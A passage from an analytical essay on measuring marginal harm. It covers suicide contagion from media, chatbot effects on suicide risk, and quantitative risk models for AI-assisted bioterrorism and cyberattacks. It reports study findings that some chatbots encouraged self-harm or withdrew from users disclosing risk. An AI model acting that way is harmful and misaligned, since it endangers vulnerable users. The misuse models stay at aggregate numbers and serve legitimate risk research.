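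The celebrity figure is better supported but probably somewhat too high. Studies with small or null results seemed to be missing, which suggests publication bias. Three of the 14 studies concerned the same actor, and keeping only the best of those three lowered the ratio to 1.10. The results also varied widely, partly because the studies covered different kinds of celebrities. Suicides rose by 17 percent in studies of entertainers and 8 percent in studies of other public figures, some of whom were regional politicians most people would not have recognised.

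### Why this evidence is stronger than the research on games

Suicide-contagion research measures additional suicides, which are the harm itself rather than a proxy like the noise blasts. Researchers also have less room to choose a favourable score, because each death counts once.

News coverage of a celebrity's death also begins on a particular day and fades within weeks, so researchers know when to look for a change. They rarely do with games, which teenagers play for years. A slow trend in poverty or drinking can't easily explain a rise in suicides that starts the day the coverage does. Coincidence would also have to account for why suicides rose more where coverage was heavier.

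Finally, the people affected tend to resemble the person in the story. Sisask and Värnik (2012), in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, reviewed 56 articles and found a strong tendency for imitators to match that person's age and gender. If suicides rise among older men but not among young women after a story about an older man, an economic shock is a less likely cause.

Researchers still make choices that can change the result, such as which stories to include, how many weeks to follow and which age groups to examine. The most important choice is how to estimate the expected number of deaths, and the case of a television series showed how much the result can depend on that estimate.

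### The dispute over "13 Reasons Why"

On March 31, 2017, Netflix released all 13 episodes of "13 Reasons Why", a drama about a teenage girl's suicide. Suicide-prevention experts had warned that it ignored guidelines for portraying suicide. In *Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) analysed American deaths by month from 2013 to 2017 in two ways.

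One was a regression that allowed for a steady trend and a seasonal pattern, then tested for a jump in April 2017. The suicide rate rose by 29 percent (interval 9 to 53 percent) among people aged 10 to 17, but did not rise significantly among people aged 18 to 29 or 30 to 64. Homicides, which the series should not have affected, did not jump either.

The other was a forecast. The team used deaths up to February 2017 to estimate the current level, trend and seasonal pattern, then projected them forward. Between April and December, there were 195 more deaths at ages 10 to 17 than forecast, with an interval from 168 to 222.

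That interval is much too narrow. It comes from treating 195 as a simple count and allowing about twice its square root on either side. But 195 is the difference between the roughly 1,346 deaths that occurred and the 1,151 that the model predicted. Even if the forecast was perfect, chance alone could move a total of 1,346 by about 70. If the forecast was 5 percent too low, the excess would shrink by 58, and if it was 17 percent too low, there would be no excess.

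#### Romer's reanalysis

Daniel Romer, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the forecast was too low. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020), he pointed out that suicide among young Americans had been rising since 2008 and that the rate for men aged 15 to 19 rose by 20 percent between 2016 and 2017. The forecast for 2017 was nearly flat, so comparing actual suicides with it would have counted any acceleration already under way as an effect of the series.

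Romer removed a curved trend from the figures for boys, along with the correlation between neighbouring months. The April rise remained, but there was an equally large rise in March, and the series was not released until the last day of March. He found no significant increase over the three months after the release. For girls, he found a small rise in April that was not statistically significant.

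Fitting the trend this way has the opposite weakness. Romer's curve covered all 60 months, nine of which came after the release. If the series had caused a lasting increase, the curve would have bent upwards to follow it, and removing the curve would have removed part of the effect. Most of 2017 also came after the release, so the 20 percent rise could partly reflect the series itself rather than an earlier trend.

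#### The reply and the answer to it

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Formal Comment* that both of their models had accounted for trends and seasons, whereas Romer had not adjusted for seasons. They stressed that he had reproduced their main finding, the April rise among boys. As for March, they noted that Netflix had been showing trailers to young people throughout the month.

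In *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), Romer replied that the forecasting method could only project a straight-line trend, and that public attention to the series did not grow until April. Discussion on Twitter increased that month, and Google searches related to suicide did not noticeably increase before April 6. It would be surprising if trailers had as much effect as the whole series, because in the studies of news coverage, deaths generally rose with exposure.

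The two sides also disagreed about who should have been affected. Bridge's team had predicted that girls would be affected most, because the main character is a girl, but found a significant rise only among boys. They later explained that boys account for most suicides at this age and that a boy in the series also attempts suicide. This explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Marsden (2017), in *The Werther Effect*, had complained that contagion research lacked a theory to guide it and interpret its data. Without a theory that predicts who will imitate whom, researchers can explain a rise in either sex after the fact.

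Other studies have not settled the question. A separate team extended the age range to 19 and found an association in both sexes, according to Bridge and colleagues. Romer noted that when that team tested individual months, March stood out for young men but April did not. The table includes two more results listed in *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of research on the series.

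| Analysis | Ages | How it handled earlier trends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge and colleagues, regression | 10 to 17 | Steady trend and seasons | 29 percent rise in April |
| Bridge and colleagues, forecast | 10 to 17 | Projection from data up to February 2017 | 195 additional deaths by December |
| Romer, 2020 | 10 to 17, boys | Curved trend over all five years | Rise in April, but no larger than in March |
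| Romer, 2022 | 10 to 29 | Removed seasons and longer trends | No effect |
| Study in Ontario, 2019 | Under 30 | Compared deaths with an expected total | 40 additional deaths (18 percent) |

Both sides accept that suicides among American boys were unusually high in the spring of 2017. The evidence that the series caused the rise is weak, mainly because the rise began in March. The evidence for the estimate of 195 extra deaths is weaker still, because the estimate also covers eight later months, over which any forecast error accumulates. In Bridge's own regression, the rate fell by about 3 percent a month after April. That decline was not statistically significant, but it would have cancelled the jump by December.

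Weekly figures could help, as Romer suggested. If deaths rose early in March, fell back and rose again in the second week of April, the series would be a more likely cause than if they stayed high throughout. This requires actual weekly counts. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* used weekly calls to a crisis line but had to estimate weekly deaths by interpolating between monthly totals, which can't show what happened within a month.

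### Whether total deaths rise or only the method changes

Media coverage of a suicide method could increase deaths by that method without increasing total suicides. Suppose a country has 1,000 suicides a month, 200 of them by one method. After heavy coverage of that method, the 200 rise by 30 percent to 260. If suicides by other methods fall from 800 to 740, the total is unchanged, so substitution is complete and the marginal harm in deaths is zero. If suicides by other methods stay at 800, all 60 deaths are additional.

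Researchers therefore have to count all suicides as well as those by the publicised method. Niederkrotenthaler's meta-analysis did both and found that the total rose by 13 percent after celebrity deaths. People switching methods may therefore explain some of the rise in suicides by the publicised method, but not all of it. The figures for totals and for particular methods come from partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other would not show how many people switched.

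Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues left out studies of methods that were new or very rare before the coverage. This made the pooled studies easier to compare but excluded cases where a report may have told people something they did not know.

Restricting access to a common method tests substitution from the other direction. Deaths by other methods usually rise by less than the number the restriction prevents, or do not rise at all, so total deaths fall. One reason some people do not switch methods is that a suicidal crisis is often short and may pass before they find an alternative.

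If restricting one suicide method prevents 100 deaths by that method, and 30 of those people die by another, the restriction has saved 70 lives. Counting only deaths by the restricted method would overstate the benefit, and assuming that people always find another way would put it at zero. Anyone who argues that a chatbot adds no harm because its information is available elsewhere also assumes full substitution. Experience with restricting suicide methods is a reason to test that assumption.

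A story could also bring forward deaths that would have happened soon anyway. Phillips looked for a dip in suicides afterwards, as Dahl and DellaVigna later did for assaults after violent films. He found no dip, so it is unlikely that the extra deaths had only moved forward by a month or two, though he could not rule out a longer shift.

### Stories that prevent deaths

Some coverage seems to reduce suicide. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who plans to end his life but is persuaded not to. Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Is the narrative the message?*, found that deaths fell after stories like Papageno's and rose after harmful ones. This would help explain why studies of general reporting find almost no effect, since they combine both kinds of story.

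Researchers can ethically test hopeful stories in a randomised trial, where they know who has seen the story. In *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 299 teenagers to watch either a video about a boy who overcomes suicidal thoughts by getting help or one on an unrelated subject, and questioned them again four weeks later. According to *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, trials in the general population suggest that such stories reduce suicidal thoughts. *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* cites a meta-analysis in which vulnerable people benefited most.

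These trials measure suicidal thoughts as a proxy for suicides because suicides are too rare. At the rate Bridge and colleagues reported for Americans aged 10 to 17 before the Netflix series, a trial with 100,000 people in each group would have about four suicides per group a year. The trials can therefore show a causal effect on thoughts, but evidence about deaths has to come from population studies, where the cause is less certain. The two kinds of evidence agree, which makes both more convincing.

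In 2017 the rapper Logic released "1-800-273-8255", a song about a man who calls a crisis line and decides to live. The title was the number of the American suicide prevention line, which people can now reach by dialling 988. Hawley and colleagues summarise a national study that found more calls to the line and fewer suicides in the periods when the public discussed the song most.

The calls make the result more persuasive than the fall in deaths alone, because they show that many people heard the message and followed it. Still, the study has the same weakness as the work on harmful stories. Nobody knows whether the people who lived had heard the song, and the estimated number of lives saved depends on a forecast of how many people would otherwise have died.

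### Reporting guidelines as a test

If coverage causes suicides, changing the coverage should prevent some. Austria introduced guidelines for journalists in 1987, and researchers promoted them in Vienna and other regions, though newspapers cooperated more in some regions than in others. Guidelines of this kind advise against describing methods, using sensational language and giving simple explanations of why someone died. Newer ones also encourage stories of recovery. Suicides fell after the guidelines appeared, most clearly in regions where the media had cooperated closely.

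This is stronger evidence than another rise in suicides after a news story, because people deliberately changed the suspected cause and the outcome moved in the predicted direction. The regional pattern also makes a national cause, such as a better economy, less likely to be the full explanation. But nobody assigned the regions at random, and those with cooperative editors may also have had better mental health services. The comparison covered 17 years before the guidelines and 18 after, long enough for much else to change.

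Results elsewhere are less clear. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 studies from 11 countries. Guidelines changed what journalists wrote, and the share of reports that left out the method, for example, rose by about a third. Only three studies, one Austrian and two Canadian, measured deaths. Their combined rate ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11, which is consistent with anything from a 16 percent fall in suicides to an 11 percent rise.

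That uncertainty is unsurprising. Suppose celebrity coverage raises suicides by 13 percent in two months of each year. Guidelines that eliminated the whole effect would lower the yearly total by only about 2 percent, well within that interval. A much more sensitive test than comparing yearly totals would be to look at the weeks after prominent deaths and compare places where reporters followed the guidelines with places where they did not. Scotti Requena's team had hoped to examine how strongly each country promoted its guidelines, but the studies did not describe this consistently.

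### Adding both signs

A single story can have both kinds of effect. Romer reports a survey of young people before and after the second season of "13 Reasons Why". Some vulnerable viewers who watched to the end were less suicidal afterwards than people who had not watched, while vulnerable viewers who stopped partway seemed to do worse. This evidence is only suggestive, because viewers chose when to stop, and those who were already getting worse may have been more likely to do so. But if both effects are real, an analysis of national suicide deaths measures only their net effect.

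Suppose a television series leads to 50 deaths and prevents 40. National statistics would almost certainly miss the net increase of 10. Someone deciding whether to withdraw the series needs that net figure, but a producer who could cut the most dangerous scene and keep the message about getting help needs both totals, because the edited version might save lives overall. Case reports usually cover only the deaths the series led to, because families and journalists learn about the people who died, while someone who watched, asked for help and recovered rarely appears in any record. The same imbalance affects what the public hears about people who discussed suicide with a chatbot.

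## Estimating what chatbots add to suicide risk

ChatGPT has more than a billion users, and some of them would die by suicide in any year even if the chatbot had no effect. At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of deaths is:

1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000

If using the chatbot raised or lowered suicide risk by 1 percent, there would be 900 more or 900 fewer deaths a year.

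The inputs are about right. Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021* (2024) gives an age-adjusted world rate of 8.8 per 100,000 for 2021. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports more than a billion weekly users. The company's consumer product lead put the figure at 1.2 billion in a November interview summarised in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which would raise the expected deaths to 108,000. Fortune (2025) reported a similar calculation by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and 10 percent of them use ChatGPT, then 1,500 users die by suicide each week, or 78,000 a year.

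Individual cases therefore can't reveal the net effect. Even if a chatbot prevented 900 deaths a year, 89,100 of its users would still die by suicide, and some of them would leave behind disturbing conversations with it. National statistics are not much better. In a country with 50,000 suicides a year, half of them among chatbot users, a 1 percent rise among users would add 250 deaths, but chance alone can move the national total by about 450. A 5 percent rise would add 1,250 deaths, but a modest improvement in mental health care could hide that increase.

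The suicide rate among users may also differ from the world rate, since rates range from 6.6 per 100,000 in South America to 11.1 in Europe and vary with age and sex. Some people may also turn to a chatbot because they are already distressed. According to Harvard Kennedy School, a study of American adults found that those who used AI more had more symptoms of depression. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, so distress probably explains part of the link. If users would have died by suicide at a rate of 12 per 100,000 without the chatbot, comparing them with a world rate of 9 would wrongly attribute 30,000 deaths to it.

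### What the evidence compares

The best-known figures come from October 2025, when OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15 percent of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among a billion users, that would be 1.5 million people a week. The estimate shows how many people might be helped or harmed, but it has no comparison group, so it does not measure the chatbot's effect on them.

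The estimate is also uncertain because the software that flags these conversations makes mistakes. Suppose 1,000 in a million users really have such a conversation. If the software catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 600 of the other 999,000, it will flag 0.15 percent of users, and 40 percent of those flags will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that small changes in method can greatly change the result.

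OpenAI's other figures compare newer models with older ones. Clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In an automated test, 91 percent of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standards, up from 77 percent for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI chose hard cases for the test, so the 9 percent that fell short is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Across the company's mental-health reviews, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

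Independent tests support the claim of improvement. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most would still help with a related writing task when the user's distress should have been apparent, sometimes while also urging the user to seek support. A test that only checks whether a reply mentions a helpline could pass replies that do both.

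Results also depend on the product. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used simulated users, including a teenage girl, and found rates of "high-intensity harm" of 8 to 12 percent for Claude and 10 to 23 percent for GPT-5.5. Chatbots can also fail by being too cautious. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the tested model seemed to withdraw as simulated users disclosed more signs of risk, which might leave a real person feeling rejected.

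All these tests measure replies, which are a proxy for what happens to people. Nobody knows how many deaths bad replies cause or good replies prevent.

#### Reports from users and doctors

In surveys, users report both harms and benefits from chatbots. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. In a survey of adult students who used an AI companion, a chatbot designed for emotional connection, 3 percent said it had prevented them from attempting suicide. Both surveys rely on people's own accounts. The students also had to guess what they would have done without the chatbot, and people are poor judges of how much a chatbot helps them even with laboratory work. Such surveys also miss the worst outcomes, because people who died after a harmful conversation can't answer them.

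Doctors' records and collections of reports have the opposite bias, because people are more likely to record harm than a quiet recovery. Researchers in Denmark searched psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots and found 181 notes about 126 patients, as PsyPost reports. They judged chatbot use potentially harmful for 38 of them, most often because it worsened delusions. Doctors may mention a chatbot mainly when it seems to have caused trouble, so 38 in 126 can't be taken as the rate of harm among patients who use chatbots. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports from people who believed a chatbot had damaged someone's mental health, and states that the reports can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

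Any count of such cases also has to allow for growth in use. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues reviewed research on people under 18 and general-purpose or companion chatbots in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, published in August 2026. They found no study that followed people over time to see how using one of these chatbots affects suicide risk, seeking help or getting treatment. They left out chatbots designed as therapy, which researchers have tested in randomised trials. A good result for a therapy chatbot would not show that a general-purpose chatbot is safe, because the products and their users differ.

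### What the person would have done instead

Even a perfect study's result would depend on what it compared the chatbot with. The figures below are invented to show how much this matters. In them, 50 in 100,000 people in a suicidal crisis die within a month if they talk to a current chatbot.

| What the person does instead | Deaths per 100,000 | What the chatbot adds |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to nobody | 55 | 5 fewer deaths |
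| Uses a search engine | 52 | 2 fewer deaths |
| Talks to a trusted friend | 45 | 5 more deaths |
| Calls a helpline | 40 | 10 more deaths |
| Talks to an older chatbot | 60 | 10 fewer deaths |

A company's new model could be safer than its old one but more dangerous than a helpline. To decide whether chatbots should discuss suicide at all, a regulator would need to know what users would do if chatbots refused. Suppose 60 percent would talk to nobody, 20 percent would use a search engine, 15 percent would talk to a friend and 5 percent would call a helpline. The death rate without the chatbot would then be about 52 per 100,000, so the chatbot would prevent about 2 deaths per 100,000. If half would talk to a friend and half to nobody, the chatbot would not change the death rate.

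There is little evidence about the real proportions. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with depression or anxiety how likely they would be to turn to chatbots, friends, professionals or anonymous online sources. Their answers are some evidence, but they don't show whom people would contact if the chatbot were unavailable. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none of whom reported calling a crisis line even though the chatbots had suggested it. For people like them, a helpline is probably the wrong comparison. The effect of helplines on deaths is also uncertain. Text-based crisis services staffed by people reduce distress in the short term, but there is too little evidence to say whether they reduce suicidal behaviour among young people.

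A short study could also miss harms that appear later. A comforting conversation may get someone through the night but also persuade them that they don't need a doctor, and a study that ended the next morning would measure only the benefit. Effects may also differ between users. A chatbot might help an isolated adult who would otherwise talk to nobody, but harm a teenager who would otherwise have told a parent. As with films and songs about suicide, an average effect near zero could hide large effects in both directions.

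### One death and a whole population

A court deciding whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death is asking a different question from a regulator estimating the chatbot's net effect. A chatbot that saves lives overall can still have contributed to one death, just as a vaccine that prevents thousands of deaths can kill someone through a rare reaction. A particular suicide may also have had nothing to do with a chatbot, even if that chatbot increases suicides overall.

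Suppose 90,900 users die by suicide in a year when 90,000 would have died without the chatbot. The chatbot could have caused 900 deaths and prevented none, or caused 5,000 and prevented 4,100. It would have caused about 1 percent of the deaths in the first case and 5.5 percent in the second. Researchers can't tell from population data which case is true, and even the correct percentage wouldn't show them which deaths the chatbot caused.

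American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If the only evidence were population data, and the chatbot never prevented a death, it would have to more than double the risk of suicide to be more likely than not the cause of a particular user's death. But courts also have evidence about the individual, such as messages, medical history and testimony. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that claims of negligence and wrongful death will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

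Even with a complete transcript, people can disagree about how a chatbot affected a user. PolitiFact reported that in one case, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed the user to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, while the family's lawyer said other replies had encouraged him. These descriptions could both be accurate, since newer models sometimes give helpful and harmful material in the same reply. Counting referrals doesn't show what the user would have done without the conversations.

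#### The state lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, sued OpenAI in separate state courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), the states are suing under consumer-protection law and claim that OpenAI misled the public about how thoroughly it tests its product. In principle, a state could prove that OpenAI misled people without showing that ChatGPT increased suicides, and even if ChatGPT reduced them overall.

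OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the incidents in the lawsuits may all have happened before then. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended. Neither the lawsuits nor the reply gives an estimate of how many deaths the old version added or the new one prevents.

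Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues that reducing companies' liability might make chatbots safer for people in distress. Because a company can be sued over a user who died but gets no credit in court for one who lived, it may prefer a chatbot that ends the conversation. This incentive is real, but lawsuits can also force companies to add protections, as Meta agreed to do on Facebook and Instagram in an August settlement with nearly every state. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether ending such conversations leads to more deaths, which nobody has measured.

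### Studies that could measure the effect

A company could randomly assign users who show signs of risk to different safety features. For example, one group could receive a helpline's number and the other an offer to connect immediately with a counsellor within the chat. Zuromski and colleagues consider this kind of "warm handoff" a priority for research.

Such a trial would have to be very large to measure deaths. Suppose 100 in 100,000 of these users would die by suicide within a year, and the better feature would prevent a tenth of those deaths. The formula used for the laboratory trials, with 1.96 in place of 1.645 because the feature might also do harm, gives about 2 million people per group. Only a company with an audience like ChatGPT's could recruit that many. Suicide attempts would be a more practical outcome to measure. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* reports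 indications of more than 20 attempts for each adult death. If attempts are 20 times as common as deaths and fall by the same proportion, about 98,000 people per group would be enough.

Researchers could not ethically give anyone a feature they believed to be worse, or withhold emergency help. Both features would have to be reasonable options, and an independent committee would need the power to stop the trial. Getting consent is harder, because asking someone in a crisis to read a form could do harm. A company might have to ask users when they open an account instead. The trial would also measure only the difference in risk between the two features, not the risk the chatbot adds compared with having no chatbot.

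#### Comparing a person with themselves

Zuromski and colleagues propose following teenagers at high risk, for instance after a hospital stay, and asking them several times a day about their mood, suicidal thoughts and whom they have contacted. Researchers could then compare periods when each teenager used a chatbot with periods when they did not. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as family history.

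Comparing a girl's days with and without chatbot conversations can mislead. If she turns to a chatbot whenever her suicidal thoughts get worse, the days with conversations will look worse even if the conversations help. Researchers should therefore compare times when she felt equally bad, with and without a conversation, and check how she felt a few hours later. Participants could share their transcripts or use a chatbot that the researchers run, though they may be less frank if they know someone will read what they write. Researchers who learn that a participant is in immediate danger also have to intervene, which changes the outcome they are measuring.

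#### Staggered model changes

The release of a new model has a known date, like a celebrity's death or the release of a film. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts on Reddit about emotional use of ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o came out. If a company introduced a new model in some regions a month before others, researchers could measure what it adds to the old one by comparing changes in emergency visits or calls to crisis lines between the regions.

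However, companies often change several things at once. In October 2025, OpenAI described a new model along with wider access to hotlines, rerouting of sensitive conversations and reminders to take breaks. A new model may also attract more users, so harm could rise even if each conversation became safer. Deliberately delaying a safer model would be hard to justify. But if a company has to introduce it gradually for technical reasons, choosing at random who gets it first would not make the average wait longer.

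#### Linking use to health records

Chat logs usually don't show what happened to a person later, and medical records rarely include chatbot use. An independent body could link the two without giving the chatbot company or the health service the other's data. Both would use the same secret key to turn names and birth dates into codes. The independent body would then match the codes, count deaths and hospital visits, and publish only totals for large groups.

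Matching would fail for people who share accounts or give a false age, and teenagers may do so especially often. People might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought their conversations could be linked to their medical records. Users would have to agree to the linkage, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

Outside researchers can't link the records alone, because companies hold the data on who used which model and how often users click through to a crisis service. Linkage also doesn't account for the possibility that distressed people use chatbots more, so it would be most useful combined with random assignment of safety features. The company would supply only a code for each consenting participant and the feature that person received, and the independent body could compare deaths and attempts between the groups without reading any conversations.

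## Turning measured gains into an estimate of harm

Even a perfect trial usually measures only one step between a new capability and a harm. Researchers can count how many volunteers complete a laboratory task with a chatbot, but the count doesn't tell them how many people want to misuse such skills or how much damage those people would do. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) noted that both the theory of how AI might increase biological risk and the tests of that theory were uncertain. Several groups have since tried to write out the whole calculation. In its simplest form, it is a chain of four factors:

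expected harm = potential actors × share who try × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 10,000 people could attempt an attack, 2 percent of them try in a given year, and 5 percent of those succeed. That makes 200 attempts and 10 successes. A new model then raises the share who try to 3 percent and the chance of success to 6 percent, which makes 300 attempts and 18 successes. The model seems to have added 8 successful attacks a year.

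A trial that measured only success rates would have shown the rise from 5 to 6 percent. Applying the new rate to the original 200 attempts gives 12 successes, 2 more than before. That estimate omits the 5 successes that 100 extra attempts would produce at the old rate, and 1 more from the higher rate on those attempts.

But 8 may be too high. Suppose 5 of the 18 successes replace equal harms that the same people would have caused by another route, which the original count of 10 left out. The total without the model would then be 15, and the net addition would be 3.

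Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total. The factor with the widest range of plausible values therefore affects the estimate most.

| What varies | Plausible range | Added successes |
|---|---|---|
| Share who try with the model (no harms replaced) | 2 to 6 percent | 2 to 26 |
| Chance of success with the model (no harms replaced) | 5 to 7 percent | 5 to 11 |
| Successes that replace other harms | 0 to 8 | 8 to 0 |

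In this example, the share who try matters most. A misuse trial can't measure it, because everyone in the trial has agreed to try.

### Bottlenecks

The chance of success usually depends on a chain of steps too. Suppose an attack has three steps, and of the people who reach each step, 90 percent complete the first, 80 percent the second and 5 percent the third. Overall, 3.6 percent succeed. A model that made the first two steps certain would raise this only to 5 percent, whereas one that doubled the success rate at the third step would raise it to 7.2 percent. The third step is a bottleneck that limits how much help with the other steps can add.

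If practical laboratory work is such a bottleneck, the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found on written biology tasks may add little harm. But the bottleneck may not last. If a later model raised success at the third step to 50 percent, perfect help with the first two steps would lift overall success from 36 to 50 percent, ten times as many percentage points as the same help added before.

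Each rate in such a chain applies only to people who got through the previous step, so researchers can't treat the rates as fixed. When a model helps less able people through an early step, the average ability of those who reach the next step falls. Ignoring this would lead researchers to overestimate how many of the people the model helped will finish.

### An estimate for biological attacks

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) worked through a chain of this kind for epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. He then asked what would change if a trial found that AI let an additional 10 percent of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and if AI could also help them plan an attack. The table shows the inputs he changed.

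| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try each year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

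Righetti also estimated how many people would avoid being caught, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic (20 percent) and how many people an epidemic would kill (2.5 million). Before any new safeguards, the AI raised the estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and estimated deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These estimates are very uncertain, with 90 percent ranges of 146 to 35,000 deaths a year without the AI and about 1,200 to 305,000 with it.

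The number of capable people rises about elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because the AI helps novices more than experts. Multiplying Righetti's central inputs suggests that the PhDs account for roughly three-quarters of the risk without AI. AI only doubles their success rate, so their share falls to about a fifth. A trial on novices would therefore have measured the group behind most of the new risk, although that group contributed little of the old risk.

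A trial could measure only the 10-point gain. Righetti doubled the share of graduates and others who would try because he judged that people are more willing to attempt something they expect to succeed at. If that share stayed the same, the increase in risk would be about half as large. The two effects also reinforce each other. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10 percent, and below 33,000 when he raised only the share of them who would try, to 1 per million. Raising both took expected deaths above 100,000.

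### When rare catastrophes dominate

Suppose 99 out of 100 successful attacks kill 10 people each and the other kills 100,000. The average is about 1,010 deaths per attack, and almost all of it comes from the one catastrophe. Someone who studied the first 50 attacks would more likely than not find no catastrophe and estimate the average at 10 deaths.

Righetti had the same difficulty with epidemics. Most of the sources he compared implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but much of that came from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. Without such epidemics, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Including or excluding them can therefore change the estimated harm by a factor of about four, which is as large as many of the effects researchers hope to measure.

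The estimate also depends on whether an author reports the median or the average. Multiplying a 0.15 percent chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, not 2,000. The 2,000 is the median, the middle result when a computer runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. Marginal harm is a difference between averages, and a few very large results pull the average up. If Righetti's results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their average is around 9,000 deaths a year.

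### Estimates for cyberattacks

Cybercrime is common enough to provide better data. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a team led by the research organisation SaferAI modelled nine kinds of attack. One is ransomware against small companies, in which criminals steal and lock a company's data and demand payment. Without AI, the team's central inputs give:

10 gangs × 200 attacks a year × 6.4 percent success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

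The team checked this estimate against outside data. Its inputs imply that these gangs, about 100 people in all, collect some $20 million a year in ransoms. If the roughly 3,000 people thought to be in the business collected the same amount per person, the total would be $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that a company tracking cryptocurrency payments reported for 2024. This supports the ransom figures, but most of the $102 million is the cost of recovery, which the comparison doesn't test.

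The team then estimated the same inputs for criminals with unrestricted access to the best AI of autumn 2025.

| Input | Without AI | With AI (90 percent range) |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 4 to 58 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 71 to 588 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 0.4% to 15% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.65 million | $0.28 million to $1.8 million |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |

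The average total is higher with AI than without it because the range extends so far upwards, although the single most likely total, $103 million, is about the same. For an AI able to solve every task in the two sets of hacking tests the team used, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. Models have improved so much since 2025 that this range is probably the better guide to the present.

Average damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for email fraud by amateurs. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause. In the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. One reason was an assumption that the AI of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers. Another was that the estimates with AI had narrower ranges than those without it, which artificially lowered the average by excluding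 some very large losses. Changing how the upper end of a range is estimated can therefore make a technology appear to reduce damage when it actually increases it.

### What defenders do with the same capability

SaferAI leaves any improvement in defence out of its calculations, reasoning that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. It also assumes that criminals can get around a model's safeguards. Both choices raise the estimates.

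In the example at the start of this section, the model raised successes from 10 to 18. If defenders used the same model to stop a third of those 18, there would be 12 successes, and the model would have added 2. If they stopped half, there would be 9, one fewer than before the model existed. They would need to stop 44 percent to bring the total back to 10. The share that defenders stop is difficult to estimate because it changes over time. An AI that finds software flaws may help attackers in the first weeks and defenders later, once companies have installed the repairs, so an estimate should state the period it covers.

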